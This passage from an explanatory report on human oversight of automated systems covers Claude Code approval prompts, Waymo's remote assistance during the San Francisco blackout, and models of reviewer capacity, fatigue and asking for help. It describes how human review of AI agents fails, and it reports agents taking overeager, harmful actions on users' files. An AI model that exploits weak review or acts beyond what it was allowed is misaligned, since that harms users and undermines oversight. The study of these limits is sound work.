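Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves, and said in March that auto mode was no "drop-in replacement" for careful human review of such systems. Its own experiment shows that switching back to Manual mode for an important job does not guarantee careful review, since the user will face the same stream of prompts that the testers mostly approved.

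Users can instead keep auto mode on and write a rule that requires a prompt for one kind of action, such as sending code to a shared repository. They can also forbid an action outright, a fixed limit that Claude Code enforces in every mode without relying on a model's judgement. An instruction in the conversation, such as "don't push", is weaker because the classifier has to find it again at each check, and it can disappear when the software condenses a long session to save space. Forbidding an action suits things the agent should never do. For actions that are sometimes necessary, a person still has to read the prompt, and Anthropic's experiment did not test whether people read more carefully when prompts are rare.

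## Robotaxis that ask a remote person: the San Francisco blackout

A coding agent can usually wait for its user's answer without harming anyone, but a car waiting in the road gets in other people's way. Waymo, a driverless-taxi company owned by Alphabet, ran into this problem on 20 December 2025, when a power cut put out traffic lights across San Francisco. Its cars send a question to remote staff when it is unclear how to proceed. That evening, so many cars sent questions at once that the staff fell behind, and some cars waited at junctions until they received an answer.

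### What the remote staff can do

Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024) compares the service to "phone-a-friend". Ryan McNamara, the company's head of operations, described it in more detail in a letter to US senator Edward Markey in February 2026. Software sends each question to an available agent trained for that kind of request. The agent answers, then returns to the pool and does not watch any car between requests. Questions range from simple ones, such as whether the cabin is clean, to requests for a path around an obstacle. Answers take "a matter of seconds" on average, and the car resolves most questions by itself before an answer arrives.

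The agents cannot steer, brake or accelerate, and the car can reject their advice. In one of Waymo's videos, a car waits for a cyclist to pass before following a suggested path. The closest thing to remote driving is a tool that moves a stopped car onto the shoulder of a fast road at 2 mph. Waymo had used it only in training. A senior team in the United States handles collisions and emergencies. According to the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), after a Waymo car hit a student in Santa Monica, an agent in Michigan called 911 and later gave the car directions to the curb.

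McNamara said about 70 agents were on duty worldwide, half of them in the Philippines, for a fleet of more than 3,000 cars. That is roughly one agent for every 43 cars, which is enough only if few cars need help at the same time.

McNamara wrote that a car stays in control and keeps making its own decisions while it waits. At a dark traffic light, that may mean standing still. Waymo (2026) told the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates driverless taxi services, in a filing that its cars treat a dead signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. Sometimes, though, a car asks an agent to confirm that it is safe to go and waits for the reply.

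### The evening of 20 December

A fire at an electrical substation left nearly a third of San Francisco without power. *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) later collected the records of the city's emergency services. The sequence below comes from those records and Waymo's filing.

| Time | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| About noon | Some traffic lights are already dark, but Waymo's cars have little trouble | Waymo |
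| 2:20 p.m. | Firefighters reach the substation, where they have to move a Waymo car that is blocking traffic | City |
| About 5 p.m. | Requests for confirmation rise far above normal and answers slow down | Waymo |
| 5:14 p.m. | An ambulance sets out, meets a stalled Waymo car and arrives 40 minutes late | City |
| 5:43 p.m. | A dispatcher asks Waymo to move a car blocking a street near a fire, and is still on hold ten minutes later | City |
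| 5:55 p.m. | Waymo suspends rides and starts parking or recalling its cars | Waymo |
| 6–8 p.m. | The city receives more reports of driverless-car problems than at any other time that day | City |

Mission Local (2025) reported groups of up to five Waymo cars stalled at corners in the rain. Mayor Daniel Lurie phoned Waymo's chief executive to ask for the cars to come off the road, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025). Service resumed the next day.

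The city counted 42 incidents involving driverless cars between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. In seven of them, stalled Waymo cars blocked public transport, in one case for 41 minutes. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times and spent more than two and a half hours on the line, mostly on hold, with one dispatcher staying on for 53 minutes. The true number of incidents was probably higher, because city staff had more urgent work than logging stalled cars. But the city also says that most of that day's 911 calls had nothing to do with driverless cars.

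### Figures that come only from Waymo

Waymo says in its defence that most of its cars handled the blackout. Three days afterwards, its *Autonomously navigating the real world* reported that they had crossed more than 7,000 dark traffic signals. At a regulator's conference on 9 January, the company cited trade secrets and declined to say how many had stalled, according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026). Three weeks later, it reported that 829 of its cars drove in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more that met the regulator's definition of needing outside help. More than 96% of these stops ended with the car driving on by itself, and in the other 60 or so, someone had to fetch the car.

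Some later accounts reported the 1,593 stops as more than 1,500 stalled cars, but each car averaged about two stops. Dividing the stops by the 7,000 crossings would not give a failure rate, because the count leaves out waits shorter than two minutes and, according to Waymo, includes some stops with other causes, such as traffic jams. Waymo has not published how many of the crossings involved a question to an agent.

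The public cannot check these figures. Waymo files detailed reports on its cars' stops with the regulator but claims confidentiality for them, so even the city cannot see them. Waymo is also the only source for the explanation. Several experts first suspected that the blackout had cut the cars' mobile connection to the remote staff, which would have looked the same from the street. City records confirm that cars stood still and that the hotline was slow, but they do not cover the queue of requests. Waymo knows of two cases in which emergency workers had to move a car themselves, while the city documented at least four.

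Waymo has not published how long the cars stood still. This is the most important missing number, because a two-minute stop and a 40-minute stop count the same. City supervisors asked about it at a hearing on 2 March 2026, but Waymo's representatives declined to answer, according to the San Francisco County Transportation Authority. They also declined to give the ratio of remote staff to cars, although McNamara's letter had included both numbers needed to calculate it two weeks earlier.

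### One cause, many questions

Each request was reasonable by itself, because a few seconds' wait at a junction does little harm and a wrong decision to go could kill someone. Waymo had introduced these confirmation requests early in its service, and says they had worked in smaller outages. But a small staff can support thousands of cars only if the cars need help at different times, and in a blackout many need it at once.

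Suppose, as an invented example, that 800 cars each need an agent 1% of the time, independently. On average, eight cars need one at any moment, and 20 agents would be too few less than 0.01% of the time. If a blackout makes each car need an agent 20% of the time, the average rises to 160 cars, eight times the number of agents, and a backlog builds up.

Normal operation gives a company little warning that one event can make many cars ask for help at once. When cars ask independently, the total number of requests varies less relative to its average as the fleet grows, so the company can keep fewer spare agents for busy periods. Better software also reduces the need for staff. McNamara wrote that Waymo's cars ask for help less and less often per mile, and that staffing "will change accordingly". If that means fewer agents per car, Waymo will have less spare capacity when a single event confuses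 the whole fleet.

The blackout also disrupted other means of clearing the roads. Waymo's facilities lost power, so the company began sending cars back to the depot at about 3 p.m. Its hotline slowed down just as emergency services needed it. Cars also blocked each other. The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith, in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, points out that staff may have to free some cars before others can move, which is difficult if the system handles every car separately. Smith had also seen poor queue management elsewhere in the industry, and thinks it can cause longer delays than a staff shortage alone would.

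Philip Koopman, who found the gap in the following-distance formula, told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars. That seems right about the slow withdrawal of the fleet. But the cars were designed to ask a remote person and then wait, and more staff would only have made the resulting problems less frequent.

### When stopping is not safe

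A stopped car satisfies the following-distance rule because it can no longer run into the car in front. But it may be blocking an ambulance behind it, which the rule doesn't cover, so whether the car is safe depends on where it has stopped.

A *minimal risk condition* is the state a driverless car should reach when it cannot continue its trip. Smith has argued for four years that the industry's standard should set a minimum for what counts as one. If a car just pauses in a live lane where a human driver would not, Smith would arguably put it in a lower category of automation, in which a person must be ready to take over.

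Other companies describe different defaults. If a truck with Aurora's self-driving system gets no answer, it carries out a safe manoeuvre such as pulling off the freeway, according to *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026). Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, told Markey that it tracks how busy its remote staff are and reduces the number of available cars if necessary. Neither company has shown publicly how its method would perform in a citywide blackout.

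Waymo's cars can also look for a place to pull over if they lose contact with the remote staff. But in Waymo's account of the blackout, the cars were waiting for late answers, and the account mentions no limit on how long a car waits before doing something else. A time limit might have led some of them to pull over early in the evening, though it would have helped less once traffic had closed in around them.

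A remote agent cannot always clear a blocked road even when there is no citywide emergency. Axios reported in *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* (2026) that a Waymo car obstructed an ambulance heading to a mass shooting in Austin, Texas, on 1 March 2026. A police officer got into the car and drove it away.

### What Waymo changed

Waymo made two changes that deal directly with the backlog. An alert now goes off when questions about dead signals suddenly increase, so staff can respond sooner. The company can also mark a whole region as blacked out, which gives the cars there more context, so they send fewer questions.

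The second change works much like a dynamic safety envelope. Someone makes one judgement about a neighbourhood, and the cars then cross its junctions at their own speed without asking about each one. But it helps only with blackouts, so it would not have solved the problems on 4 July 2026, when Waymo cars blocked traffic in San Francisco again. Some had run out of charge (Popa, 2026, *Waymo robotaxis stalled and caught fire on July 4*), and others got stuck among the crowds at a fireworks display.

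At the March hearing, Waymo's representatives also described a new system for ranking urgent problems and better staffing during major incidents. According to KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026), they could not say how many people the company had added, and they would not commit to connecting the city's "avoid the area" notices to the cars' software. The city had sent two of these notices about the fire on the evening of the blackout, at 5:32 and 5:37 p.m., but a Waymo car still blocked a fire crew.

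### What critics want regulators to require

Koopman and Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road safety regulator, want robotaxi companies to need further permits once their fleets pass a certain size. In Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises*, Koopman adds that regulators should demand proof that the cars can handle an earthquake. Cummings wants federal rules for remote operations, including a backup for catastrophic failures. Smith and the law professor Matthew Wansley had already called for emergency plans that account for lost communications and overwhelmed remote staff.

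San Francisco asked the state to make such plans compulsory, with stricter requirements for larger fleets. Companies would have to consult the emergency services, rehearse the plans with them if asked, and disclose how many times their cars stopped, where and for how long. A state law already required companies, from July 2026, to connect emergency workers to a human operator within 30 seconds. After the July gridlock, Lurie wrote to the state's transportation secretary that "regulating for typical conditions is no longer enough", according to KQED's *San Francisco Mayor Daniel Lurie Calls on State to Tighten Autonomous Vehicle* (2026).

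Waymo told the regulator that the blackout raised no safety or reliability issue that required new rules. By the company's own count, its cars had 90% fewer crashes causing serious injury than human drivers in the same areas, across 127 million miles. But that figure doesn't cover harms such as a delayed ambulance. The fleet is also growing quickly, from more than 3,000 cars in February 2026 to 4,488 by late November, when *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reported that all of them were under recall. By then California had banned them from its freeways for repeatedly entering construction zones, according to *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026).

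Regulators would need better data to set a standard for remote help. All seven companies that Senator Edward J. Markey asked refused to say how often their remote staff step in, according to his office's report, *Remote Back Seat Operators*. Those that disclosed their connection delays gave one-way averages of between about a tenth and a third of a second, far too short to explain a two-minute stop. For the full time from question to answer, Waymo gave only an average, "a matter of seconds", so regulators can't tell from it how long answers took on the worst evening of the year.

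### A wrong answer about a school bus

A remote person's quick answer can also be wrong. On the morning of 12 January 2026, a school bus in Austin stopped to pick up children, with its red lights flashing and its stop arms out. Texas law requires drivers to stop in this situation. In *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the NTSB gives a preliminary account based partly on video. An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop. It sent the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" and a remote agent in Michigan replied "No". The car then drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out. Five other vehicles also passed illegally, four of them before the agent replied. Nobody was hurt, and the NTSB is still investigating the cause.

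Markey's office asked whether the agent had a US driving licence and whether a slow connection had delivered an outdated picture. Neither is a likely explanation. Waymo's agents without US licences work overseas. The median delay to its American centres is 0.15 seconds, and the bus was standing still. The agent may have misread the scene. Waymo measures its agents on speed as well as correctness, but nothing published so far shows that haste contributed.

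The Austin case supports Markey's doubts about the companies' assurance that their cars will ignore dangerous advice. A car can check a suggested path against its own sensors and detect a cyclist in the way. But the Austin car had asked about a fact its software had not settled, so it had little basis for rejecting the answer. It had already correctly stopped, and it could safely have waited until the bus moved off, unlike a car at a dark junction.

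## When repeated human feedback is too slow or too costly

Whether a system should ask a person depends on what happens while it waits, as the school bus in Austin and the blackout in San Francisco illustrate. It also depends on how many other questions the person has to answer, how well they answer them and, if a model learns from the answers, how long each round of learning takes. A simple calculation can test each of these conditions.

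### Deadline

A question has to reach a person, wait its turn, get an answer and travel back. If harm would occur after a time $t_{\text{harm}}$, asking helps only if

$$t_{\text{send}} + t_{\text{queue}} + t_{\text{judge}} + t_{\text{reply}} < t_{\text{harm}}$$

or if the system has a safe way to wait.

Suppose a car travelling at 13 m/s (47 km/h) detects something in its lane 60 metres ahead and sends a query to a person, who must decide whether it is an empty box or a block of concrete. The message takes 0.2 seconds each way, no other queries are waiting, and the person answers in 5 seconds. The car would cover 70 metres in those 5.4 seconds, so it has to brake before the answer arrives.

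Many answers can miss a deadline even when the average answer time is well below it. Suppose answer times follow an exponential distribution with a mean of 5 seconds, so most answers are quick and a few are very slow. The chance that an answer takes more than 20 seconds is then $e^{-4}$, or 1.8%. A fleet that asks 10,000 questions a day would wait more than 20 seconds for about 180 of the answers, even without a blackout.

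Waiting for human feedback is safe for some systems but not others. Ray's theory of gates assumes that a blocked action has no effect on the outside world, so blocking can never break a safety rule. Ray points out that this leaves out the delay, the agent's retries and anything else a block sets off. The assumption is reasonable for an unsent payment, but not for a car stopped in traffic or a program that stops after moving half of a database. Stock exchanges avoid the problem by fixing in advance how a halt starts and ends.

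If a person has too little time to respond and the system cannot safely wait, the person can help only by setting a limit beforehand, such as a minimum following distance or a cap on a broker's orders.

### Capacity

Even a quick reviewer misses deadlines when requests arrive faster than the whole team can answer them. Let $N$ be the number of reviewers, $s$ the time each review takes and $\lambda$ the number of requests arriving per minute. The team clears $N/s$ requests a minute. If more than that arrive, then after $t$ minutes

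$$\text{backlog} = \left(\lambda - \frac{N}{s}\right)t \qquad\text{and}\qquad \text{delay} = \frac{\text{backlog}}{N/s}$$

Suppose 60 reviewers each take 30 seconds per request, so together they clear 120 requests a minute. If an emergency raises requests to 180 a minute, the backlog grows by 60 a minute. After 20 minutes, 1,200 requests are waiting, and a new one waits ten minutes.

The delay can last long after the emergency ends. If requests then drop to 110 a minute, the team clears only 10 requests a minute from the backlog and needs two hours to finish it. Keeping reviewers 92% busy, as this company normally does, saves money on ordinary days but slows recovery from an emergency. Thirty more reviewers would have stopped the backlog from growing, but only if they had already been working when the emergency began.

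Queues also form when a team has enough people on average, because requests bunch together by chance. For a single reviewer who is busy for a share $u$ of the time and takes an average of $s$ per review, a standard formula gives the average wait as $s \times u/(1-u)$, if requests arrive independently and review times vary as in the exponential example. With 30-second reviews, the wait is 30 seconds at 50% busy, 2 minutes at 80% and nine and a half minutes at 95%. Larger teams have shorter waits at the same load, since any free reviewer can take the next request. But the formula assumes that requests arrive independently, which they did not in the San Francisco blackout.

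*Reverse to Advance* (2026) reports how long a person spent helping one robot learn each of four tasks, and uses those times to estimate the load from ten robots at once. On a task with test tubes, the person stepped in for 42 of 1,365 seconds, so ten robots would take up 30.8% of one operator's time. The other three tasks would take between 8.5% and 23.6%. The paper warns that these averages don't establish a maximum for how many robots call at the same moment or how long they wait. It proposes staggering the robots' work and pausing only the one that needs help, which is possible because a robot arm at a workbench can wait safely. Nobody has yet tested this with ten robots.

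### Fan-out

Researchers who study how people work with robots call the number of machines that one operator can handle the *fan-out*. Olsen and Wood (2004), in *Fan-out*, estimated it as

$$\text{fan-out} = \frac{\text{activity time}}{\text{interaction time}}$$

Activity time is how long a robot makes useful progress after a command, and interaction time is how long the operator spends on the robot each time. A factory robot that runs for months after a day of setup has a very high fan-out. An ordinary car has a fan-out of about one, because it needs steering for almost as long as it moves.

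The formula shows how an emergency reduces the number of cars a remote agent can serve. Waymo had roughly one agent on duty for every 43 cars. If each request for help took 30 seconds to handle (an invented figure), one agent could serve 43 cars only if each car requested help no more than once every 21.5 minutes. If a blackout made every car request help once every two minutes, the fan-out would drop to four cars per agent.

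*FleetScape* (2026) used the formula to decide how many drones to give each pilot in a study. In early trials, a take-off after charging needed about 5 seconds of the pilot's attention, manual control after a warning needed 38, and planning a new route needed 51. Each drone needed the pilot about every 263 seconds, and half of these interactions were take-offs. That implies a fan-out of between 9 and 12, depending on the mix of the other two jobs. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023), a report on robot swarms, cites a similar range of 8 to 12 from earlier research. Its formula is slightly different because it adds the interaction time to the time a robot can be left alone before dividing.

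These estimates are usually too high. Interaction time includes monitoring all the robots, choosing one, remembering what it was doing and working out what is wrong, as well as giving the command. Olsen and Wood expected monitoring and choosing to take longer as robots were added, which would lower the fan-out. Their first attempt to measure how long a robot could be left alone also gave figures that were too high, because users didn't trust the robots and stepped in sooner than that. *Fan-Out Revisited* (2025) addresses this problem with a new model that separates how long a robot can really manage alone from how long its operator thinks it can. The wider the gap, the fewer robots the operator can handle. In its study, the two most common older models both overestimated the fan-out.

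Waiting further lowers the number of drones one operator can handle. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Remote Supervision of Multiple Unmanned Vehicles*, simulated one operator in charge of several drones. When they included the time drones spent waiting, the predicted capacity fell by up to 67%, which would reduce a fan-out of 12 to 4. The largest part of the wait came from operators losing track of the situation. Even when the drones were highly automated and the operator dealt only with exceptions, this alone cut capacity by 36%.

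An operator can serve more machines if one command covers several of them. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* notes that the operator's effort grows in proportion to the number of robots when they work independently. It grows more slowly when the operator can direct them as a group. For example, an operator can mark a neighbourhood as blacked out for a whole fleet of cars. A shared command works only when the machines all have the same problem, which is also when individual questions cause the longest queues.

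### Attention

A reviewer can answer on time and still approve something harmful. One way to measure the cost is to calculate how much reviewing it takes to stop one harmful action:

$$\text{time per harmful action stopped} = \frac{\text{time per review}}{\text{share harmful} \times \text{share caught}}$$

Suppose a review takes 5 seconds, one action in 1,000 is harmful, and the reviewer catches 13.6% of the harmful ones, as Anthropic's testers did. Catching one harmful action then takes an average of 5 ÷ (0.001 × 0.136) seconds, or about 10 hours. In that time the reviewer answers about 7,350 prompts and approves about six other harmful actions. As with training the Atari blocker, the labour needed rises as harmful actions become rarer.

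Reviewing actions more carefully need not take more time per harmful action stopped. If a reviewer who spent 30 seconds on each action caught 80% of the harmful ones, the time per harmful action stopped would still be about 10 hours, and far fewer harmful actions would get through. But the total time to review a thousand actions would rise from an hour and 23 minutes, at 5 seconds each, to more than eight hours, and few people would use a coding agent that needed a full-time reviewer.

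Showing people fewer harmless actions is usually better. In Anthropic's March figures, the fast filter in Claude Code flagged 8.5% of ordinary actions and 93.4% of overeager ones. If a filter did equally well when one action in 1,000 was harmful, a person would see only 86 of every 1,000 actions, and about one in 92 of those would be harmful. The person would spend 56 minutes for each harmful action stopped, down from 10 hours, even if they were no more alert than before. But nobody would see the 6.6% of harmful actions that the filter missed.

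User review can fail because there are too many prompts or because the prompts don't show what an action will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents working on people's files, and found that user review contributed to the problem in 105. In 80 reports, users had turned on automatic approval, accepting the risk to avoid hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the files, so even an attentive user might not notice the danger. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it allows any code in the script to run. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that keeping a person in the loop is a solution only if that person can "independently see into the loop".

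A company may not notice that its reviewers have stopped catching anything. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) calls this "oversight saturation" and warns that it can begin long before any particular failure gets through. Reviewers grow tired of prompts and may eventually lose the skills the job requires. The approval rate alone does not show how much they miss, so to measure this a company would have to plant known bad actions among the real ones, as Anthropic did with its testers.

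### Rounds

When people's judgements train a model, the wait depends on the number of training rounds as well as the number of labels:

$$\text{total time} = \frac{\text{labels}}{\text{batch size}} \times \text{time per round}$$

rounded up to a whole number of rounds. In the Gemma experiment, fewer than 20,000 labels in batches of 64 did the work of 200,000 labels collected once. Using 20,000 as a round figure, that makes 313 rounds. A model supplied those labels, so the delay was short, but people would need time to judge every batch.

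Suppose a person takes 30 seconds to choose between two answers. A company that wants 200,000 labels in one batch can hire 100 raters, who finish in just over two working days, and then spend a day training the model.

| Procedure | Labels | Rounds | Time spent judging | Total wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All at once | 200,000 | 1 | 1,667 hours | About 3 days |
| Batches of 64, five minutes a round | 20,000 | 313 | 167 hours | 26 hours |
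| Batches of 64, a day a round | 20,000 | 313 | 167 hours | 313 days |
| Batches of 2,000, a day a round | 20,000 | 10 | 167 hours | 10 days |

If the company runs one round of feedback a day, it needs a tenth of the labels but waits about 100 times as long. At Anthropic's weekly pace in 2022, 313 rounds would take six years. Larger batches shorten the wait, but the later labels in each batch describe a more outdated model, so the company may need more than 20,000 labels in total.

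Five-minute rounds are possible only if raters are always ready. Eight raters could judge eight pairs each in four minutes, leaving one minute to update the model, and the company would pay them for about 209 hours in total. If it hired 64 raters to judge one pair each, they would finish in 30 seconds and then sit idle until the next batch. The company would then pay for about 1,670 hours, as many as for the 200,000 labels, so it would save nothing.

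### What is proved about asking for help

All four tests are easier to pass if the system asks for help less often, but it may then stop asking when it needs to. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) studies when an agent can safely ask a human mentor less and less often.

In Plaut and colleagues' setup, an agent either acts or asks a mentor for help at each step. When asked, the mentor shows what they would do. Every action has some probability of avoiding catastrophe, meaning harm that nobody can repair. The agent never learns these probabilities. Its overall chance of avoiding catastrophe is their product, so small risks add up. An agent that is 99.9% safe at every step has only a 37% chance of getting through 1,000 steps. Most learning theory requires only that the average mistake shrink over time, which is not enough here. Plaut and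 colleagues require the total gap between the mentor's chance of avoiding catastrophe and the agent's to shrink towards zero.

Their first result is that, in general, if an agent's questions become an ever smaller share of its steps, then in the worst case it is almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even if the mentor never would. The proof describes each situation by a number between 0 and 1 and divides that range into many sections. Each section has its own safe action, and learning the safe action for one section reveals nothing about the others.

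Suppose there are 10,000 sections and a wrong action has, on average, a 1 in 40,000 chance of causing a catastrophe. An agent that asks 1,000 questions in a million steps has to guess in at least 9,000 of them. If half of those guesses are wrong, it takes about 450,000 wrong actions, and its chance of avoiding catastrophe is about $e^{-11}$, or 1 in 60,000.

The second result is positive but needs more assumptions. One is *local generalization*, which means that an action the mentor chose in one situation is nearly as safe in a similar one. The negative result holds even with this assumption, so the second result also requires the agent to know a family of rules that includes the mentor's and is simple enough to learn when mistakes do no lasting harm. "Brake when the gap is below some fixed distance" is one such family, if the situations do not cluster too heavily on a few exact distances.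 Under these conditions, the agent's extra risk of catastrophe and the share of steps on which it asks the mentor both shrink towards zero.

The agent keeps a score for each candidate rule, lowers the scores of rules that conflict with the mentor's answers, and usually follows a high-scoring rule. But before it acts, it looks for a similar situation in which the mentor chose the same action, and asks the mentor if it finds none. Suppose the mentor has braked at a gap of 20 metres and driven on at 40. If the agent's rule is to drive on at 39 metres, it can do so because 39 is close to 40, but it would have to ask before driving on at 28 metres because it has no nearby example.

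*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends the result to agents that also have to do their job well, since an agent can easily be safe by doing nothing. It compares the agent's total reward with what the mentor would have earned from the same starting point, so any reward the agent loses by getting into a bad state counts against it. The paper proves that the average shortfall per step shrinks towards zero, even though nobody resets the agent after a mistake. As in the earlier result, the agent asks for help on an ever smaller share of steps.

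The number of questions falls very slowly, however. If it takes $n$ numbers to describe a situation, the guaranteed share of steps with a question after $T$ steps shrinks roughly as

$$T^{-1/(2n+2)}$$

Leaving out constants, the share of steps on which the agent asks for help is about 3% after a million steps if one number is enough to describe a situation, but 53% if it takes ten. With ten numbers, the share would fall to 10% only after $10^{22}$ steps. These figures are upper limits, and a real agent might ask much less often. Plaut and colleagues accept that the improvement is slight when situations take many numbers to describe, and that the method is not ready for practical use. They suggest giving the agent recorded examples at the start, so that it has less to learn by asking. The method also needs a perfect way to tell how similar two situations are, which nobody knows how to build.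 Without one, a car might mistake an unlit traffic light for a familiar green one and not ask for help.

The theory also assumes that the mentor always answers before the agent acts, never tires and follows the same rule throughout, which is most of what the deadline, capacity and attention tests check. The proofs limit the total number of questions but not how many arrive at once from a fleet. They also compare the agent only with its mentor, so an agent that learned from someone who approves most of the dangerous commands would do the same. Plaut and colleagues say that if no mentor is almost always safe, it may be better to avoid the application.

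### Fitting the questions to a tiring reviewer

Other researchers have dropped the assumption that the person never tires. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, modelled a reviewer who makes no mistakes for the first $C$ reviews and then gets worse. After $\ell$ reviews, the chance of judging a dangerous action correctly is

$$r(\ell) = \max\{0.2,\; 1 - 0.02 \times \max(0,\, \ell - C)\}$$

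If $C$ is 25, the reviewer is right every time up to the 25th review, 60% of the time at the 45th and 20% of the time from the 65th onwards. Turan applied this model to 125 actions that a coding agent might propose. An automated guard scored each action for risk and escalated those above a threshold to the simulated reviewer. A high threshold lets dangerous actions through without review, but a low one sends the reviewer so many actions that they tire and let dangerous ones through.

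| Reviews before fatigue ($C$) | Best share of actions to escalate | Dangerous actions let through at that share | Dangerous actions let through if everything is escalated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Asking a reviewer about every action was never the safest choice, but Turan notes that this result follows from the assumed fatigue curve and is not a finding about real people. The 125 actions were also unusually hard, and two-thirds of them needed approval or blocking. In ordinary work nearly all actions are harmless, so a guard could probably escalate a much smaller share. The assumption that a fresh reviewer makes no mistakes is also optimistic, since Anthropic's testers missed most dangerous commands even early in a session.

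People may disagree about which actions a reviewer should stop. Turan had a language model label the same 125 actions in the role of three different reviewers. The cautious reviewer labelled 45 of them safe, and the pragmatic one 87. If human reviewers differ as much as these simulated ones, the share of harmful actions caught depends partly on whose list of harmful actions a company uses.

Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues (2026), in *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*, trained a system to decide case by case whether a person or a model should classify an image. It counts how many images the person has already judged. Their simulated person improves at first while settling into the task, then tires. Training also keeps the share of images sent to the person between a lower and an upper limit, so a company could match that share to its staff. The system was more accurate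 than earlier methods on four image datasets, whatever share the person handled. The simulated person recovers overnight but never during a session, so the system cannot learn when a short break would help.

The number of cases a person has handled is a rough guide to how accurate they currently are. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) instead describes a system that learns how a person's accuracy changes over a session and checks this against their recent answers. The paper cites a study in which 197 radiologists correctly cleared 82.7% of healthy mammograms early in the morning but 71.7% late in the morning. In one test, simulated labellers followed the accuracy curves of three real people who had labelled photographs. Adapting to those curves raised the combined accuracy of person and model by 0.9 to 3.5 percentage points, compared with a system that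 ignored time.

Mou and colleagues also replayed the three people's actual answers. The gains were similar, though the smallest could have been due to chance. Most of the benefit came from knowing the usual pattern of a session. Withholding all information about whether the person had been right made results at most 0.36 points worse, because the simulated people followed the same pattern in testing as in training. This information mattered more when accuracy dropped unexpectedly. But the system learns how a person is doing only from the cases it sends them, so if it stops asking someone who is tired, it cannot tell when they have recovered. Mou and colleagues suggest sending that person an occasional case to check. They also warn that an employer could use these accuracy records to monitor staff.

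These methods are promising for work such as reading scans, where a model can take over from a tired person and somebody can later check who was right. They are harder to apply to unsafe systems, because companies put a person in the loop where they do not trust the model to decide alone. When the reviewer tires, the safer response may be to bring in a second reviewer, slow the system down or stop it. The person also answers immediately in all of these simulations, so they do not test what happens when a tired reviewer has a queue.

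### The seven cases compared

Hiring more people solves only one problem directly, a shortage of capacity. If people can't answer before a deadline, the system needs a limit set in advance or a safe way to wait. If they aren't paying enough attention, they need fewer and clearer questions. Slow rounds of feedback call for larger batches or faster updates. The table applies the tests to the seven cases, including the account-banning system, which is Manheim's hypothetical example.

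| Case | Speed of action | Speed of human response | What the person judges | What happens without an answer | Test that fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trading halts | Many orders a second | Minutes, during a 15-minute halt | Whether to trade, and at what price | Trading resumes on schedule, unless the halt closed the market for the day | Deadline for single orders, which the halt avoids |
| System that bans propaganda accounts | About 100 bans an hour | Hours, or up to a day | Whether a change in the number of bans is an attack | The system carries on or pauses, as people decided beforehand | Deadline, if harm is permanent or the alarm comes late |
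| Atari agents with a blocker | One frame at a time, slowed for the person | 0.8 seconds in Pong | One proposed action | The game waits | Attention, once catastrophes become rare |
| Language models trained on preference labels | Seconds per answer | Seconds or minutes per label, days or weeks per round | Which of two answers is better | The next round of training waits | Rounds, if batches are small and each round is slow |
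| Composer and GPT-4o | Seconds per answer or edit | Up to an hour for a reaction to Composer, days for the complaints about GPT-4o | An answer or edit the user already has | The current version stays in use | Deadline for the first users, and attention for faults that users like or overlook |
| Claude Code with approval prompts | An action every few seconds | Seconds, if the user is at the keyboard | One command | The agent waits | Attention |
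| Waymo's cars in the blackout | Continuous driving | Normally seconds, much longer in the blackout | Whether it is safe to go | The car may stand in the road | Capacity, and then deadline |
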